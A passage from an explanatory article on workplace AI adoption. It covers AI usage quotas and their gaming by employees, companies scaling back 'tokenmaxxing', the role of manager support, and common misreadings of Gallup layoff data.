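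Managers could reward results instead of token use. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding completed tasks per unit of cost, with someone other than the worker verifying that each task is complete. In the paper's simulations, this made AI-assisted work more efficient than rewarding token use did, with little loss of performance. It would be harder in real workplaces, where much of the work has no simple test of completion. And if Ana were rewarded for the number of faults she fixed, she could choose the easy ones.

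### What happened when a company set a target

The best evidence on usage targets comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The study covers every query that about 5,000 employees of a large medical-device company in China sent to an internal AI assistant between March and December 2025.

Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required everyone covered to send at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated ones. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. The requirement probably brought in many new users, though the researchers cannot measure its effect because it began everywhere at once.

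Many people who used the assistant seem to have been filling a quota. Of those who used it in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Use rose sharply in the last days of each month. The researchers classified 31% of the queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work.

After complaints that meeting the target took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100 in July. Some branches treated the memo announcing the change as binding and others as a suggestion, so 19 branches switched at once, some switched later, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare branches with different targets in the same month.

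The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee a month. About 26 of those were repeated or off-task, so useful queries barely changed. Among the 500 or so sales employees whose results the researchers could see, monthly sales rose by 7%. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13% (calculated from the published standard error), and it comes from only eight branches. The result is still good evidence that more AI use does not always mean more output.

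Gong and colleagues do not conclude that lower targets are always better, because a very low target might not persuade anyone to try the tool. They also did not test having no target.

A separate field study suggests that temporarily requiring staff to use AI can work. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* describes a Chinese online education company whose sales staff underused an algorithm meant to help them match teachers with prospective students. Researchers made its use mandatory for a time, mainly to evaluate the tool fairly. CUHK Business School reports that, to the researchers' surprise, staff kept using it afterwards. Because the requirement covered one tool for one task, it probably left less room for pointless use than a monthly quota of queries on any subject.

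If quotas become common, AI use will also become a worse indicator of readiness. In its technology comparison, Gallup would count an employee who sent 200 throwaway queries in the last week of every month as using AI at least monthly, the same as someone who had built AI into their work.

### Employers' retreat from usage targets

Several large American companies encouraged heavy AI use early in 2026 but began to limit it by summer. Employees called the race to use more tokens "tokenmaxxing". The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) reports that staff at Meta and Amazon competed on token-use leaderboards that both companies have since taken down. Meta told employees in June that it would limit AI use after an "exponential increase" in costs.

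Uber spent its planned AI budget for the year in about four months. It now caps spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each coding tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*. Walmart has set limits too.

Employers cut back on AI mainly because of its cost, but also because some staff gamed the usage rankings. The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026) describes how Amazon's leaderboard encouraged some staff to run tasks that raised their ranking but didn't necessarily solve a problem. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that nobody should use AI tools just for the sake of it, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar*. By July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was reporting that companies' costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

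These companies have not given up on AI, and the limits don't mean that using it no longer matters. But an employee who used as many tokens as possible in March to impress a manager could have looked wasteful by June. Managers are more likely to keep valuing good results from moderate use than heavy use for its own sake.

### Mandates and manager support

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that requiring employees to use AI can backfire. The excerpts in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) describe employers that require a certain number of tokens or hours on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford University, told the newspaper that people can use many tokens without creating much value. His research suggests that a mandate may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and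 look for ways just to meet the requirement.

Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes that research, which Karunakaran did with Roshni Raveendhran and Tami Kim. They interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company, and spent nearly two years observing two similar divisions of the law firm. Both divisions had the same AI tool for drafting documents. One manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. The other asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had never had time to do, then suggested that the tool could free up time for more interesting work. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more than those in the first.

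The second manager also provided training, weekly lunches for sharing tips, and time to experiment, so the study cannot separate the effect of the sales pitch from that of the practical help. With only two divisions, other differences between the managers or their teams could also have mattered. The study measured how much people used the tool and how they felt about their work, not whether they were safer from layoffs.

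Gallup reports that in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports their team's use of it are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it frequently. Only 36% strongly agree. Gallup recommends fairly ordinary kinds of support, such as answering questions, using AI oneself and showing how it applies to the team's daily tasks.

Gallup calls manager support the "strongest driver" of adoption, but the 1.7 figure is also only an association. Managers may support AI most where it is already useful, and employees who like using it may notice their manager's encouragement more. How well AI fits with existing systems matters about as much in Gallup's data. Kemp reports that 88% of employees who strongly agree that AI fits well with their systems are frequent users, compared with 55% of others. A manager's support may achieve little if the tool cannot open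 the team's files.

Practical support, such as training and time to experiment, is a better first step than a quota. It can help people even if measured AI use does not rise, while queries sent only to meet a target help nobody. If a manager sets a target, Gong and colleagues' results suggest keeping it modest, reviewing a sample of what people use AI for, and being ready to lower it.

### Common misreadings of the finding

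Some news coverage of the finding reads a percentage backwards or treats an association as a cause. Fox Business wrote that "among laid-off tech workers", infrequent AI users were three times more likely to lose their jobs, but everyone in that group had already been laid off. HRD presented the data as showing which workers employers cut first "and why", but Gallup did not ask employers how they chose whom to lay off.

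| Misreading | Correct statement |
|---|---|
| 18% of technology workers who don't use AI will be laid off. | Technology workers who used AI less than monthly had an 18% predicted probability of being out of work because of a layoff in February 2026. Some of them did use AI, a few times a year. The raw counts suggest 9% to 11%, and neither figure is a forecast. |
| Using AI cuts your risk by two thirds. | Technology workers who used AI at least monthly had a third of the predicted probability of those who used it less. Gallup did not measure what happens to people who start. |
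| 62% of people who don't use AI were laid off. | 62% of laid-off people were non-users. About 3% of non-users were out of work because of a layoff. |
| Anyone who avoids AI faces triple the risk. | The threefold gap applies only to the technology industry. Elsewhere, the reported probabilities are about 5% and 3%. |
| The more you use AI, the safer your job. | Across the whole workforce, frequent users had about the same laid-off share as infrequent users. |
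| AI is replacing the people who don't use it. | Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the primary cause, and Gallup did not report how often those people had used AI. |
| A supportive manager makes employees 1.7 times as likely to use AI frequently. | Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to be frequent users. The support may not be the cause. |
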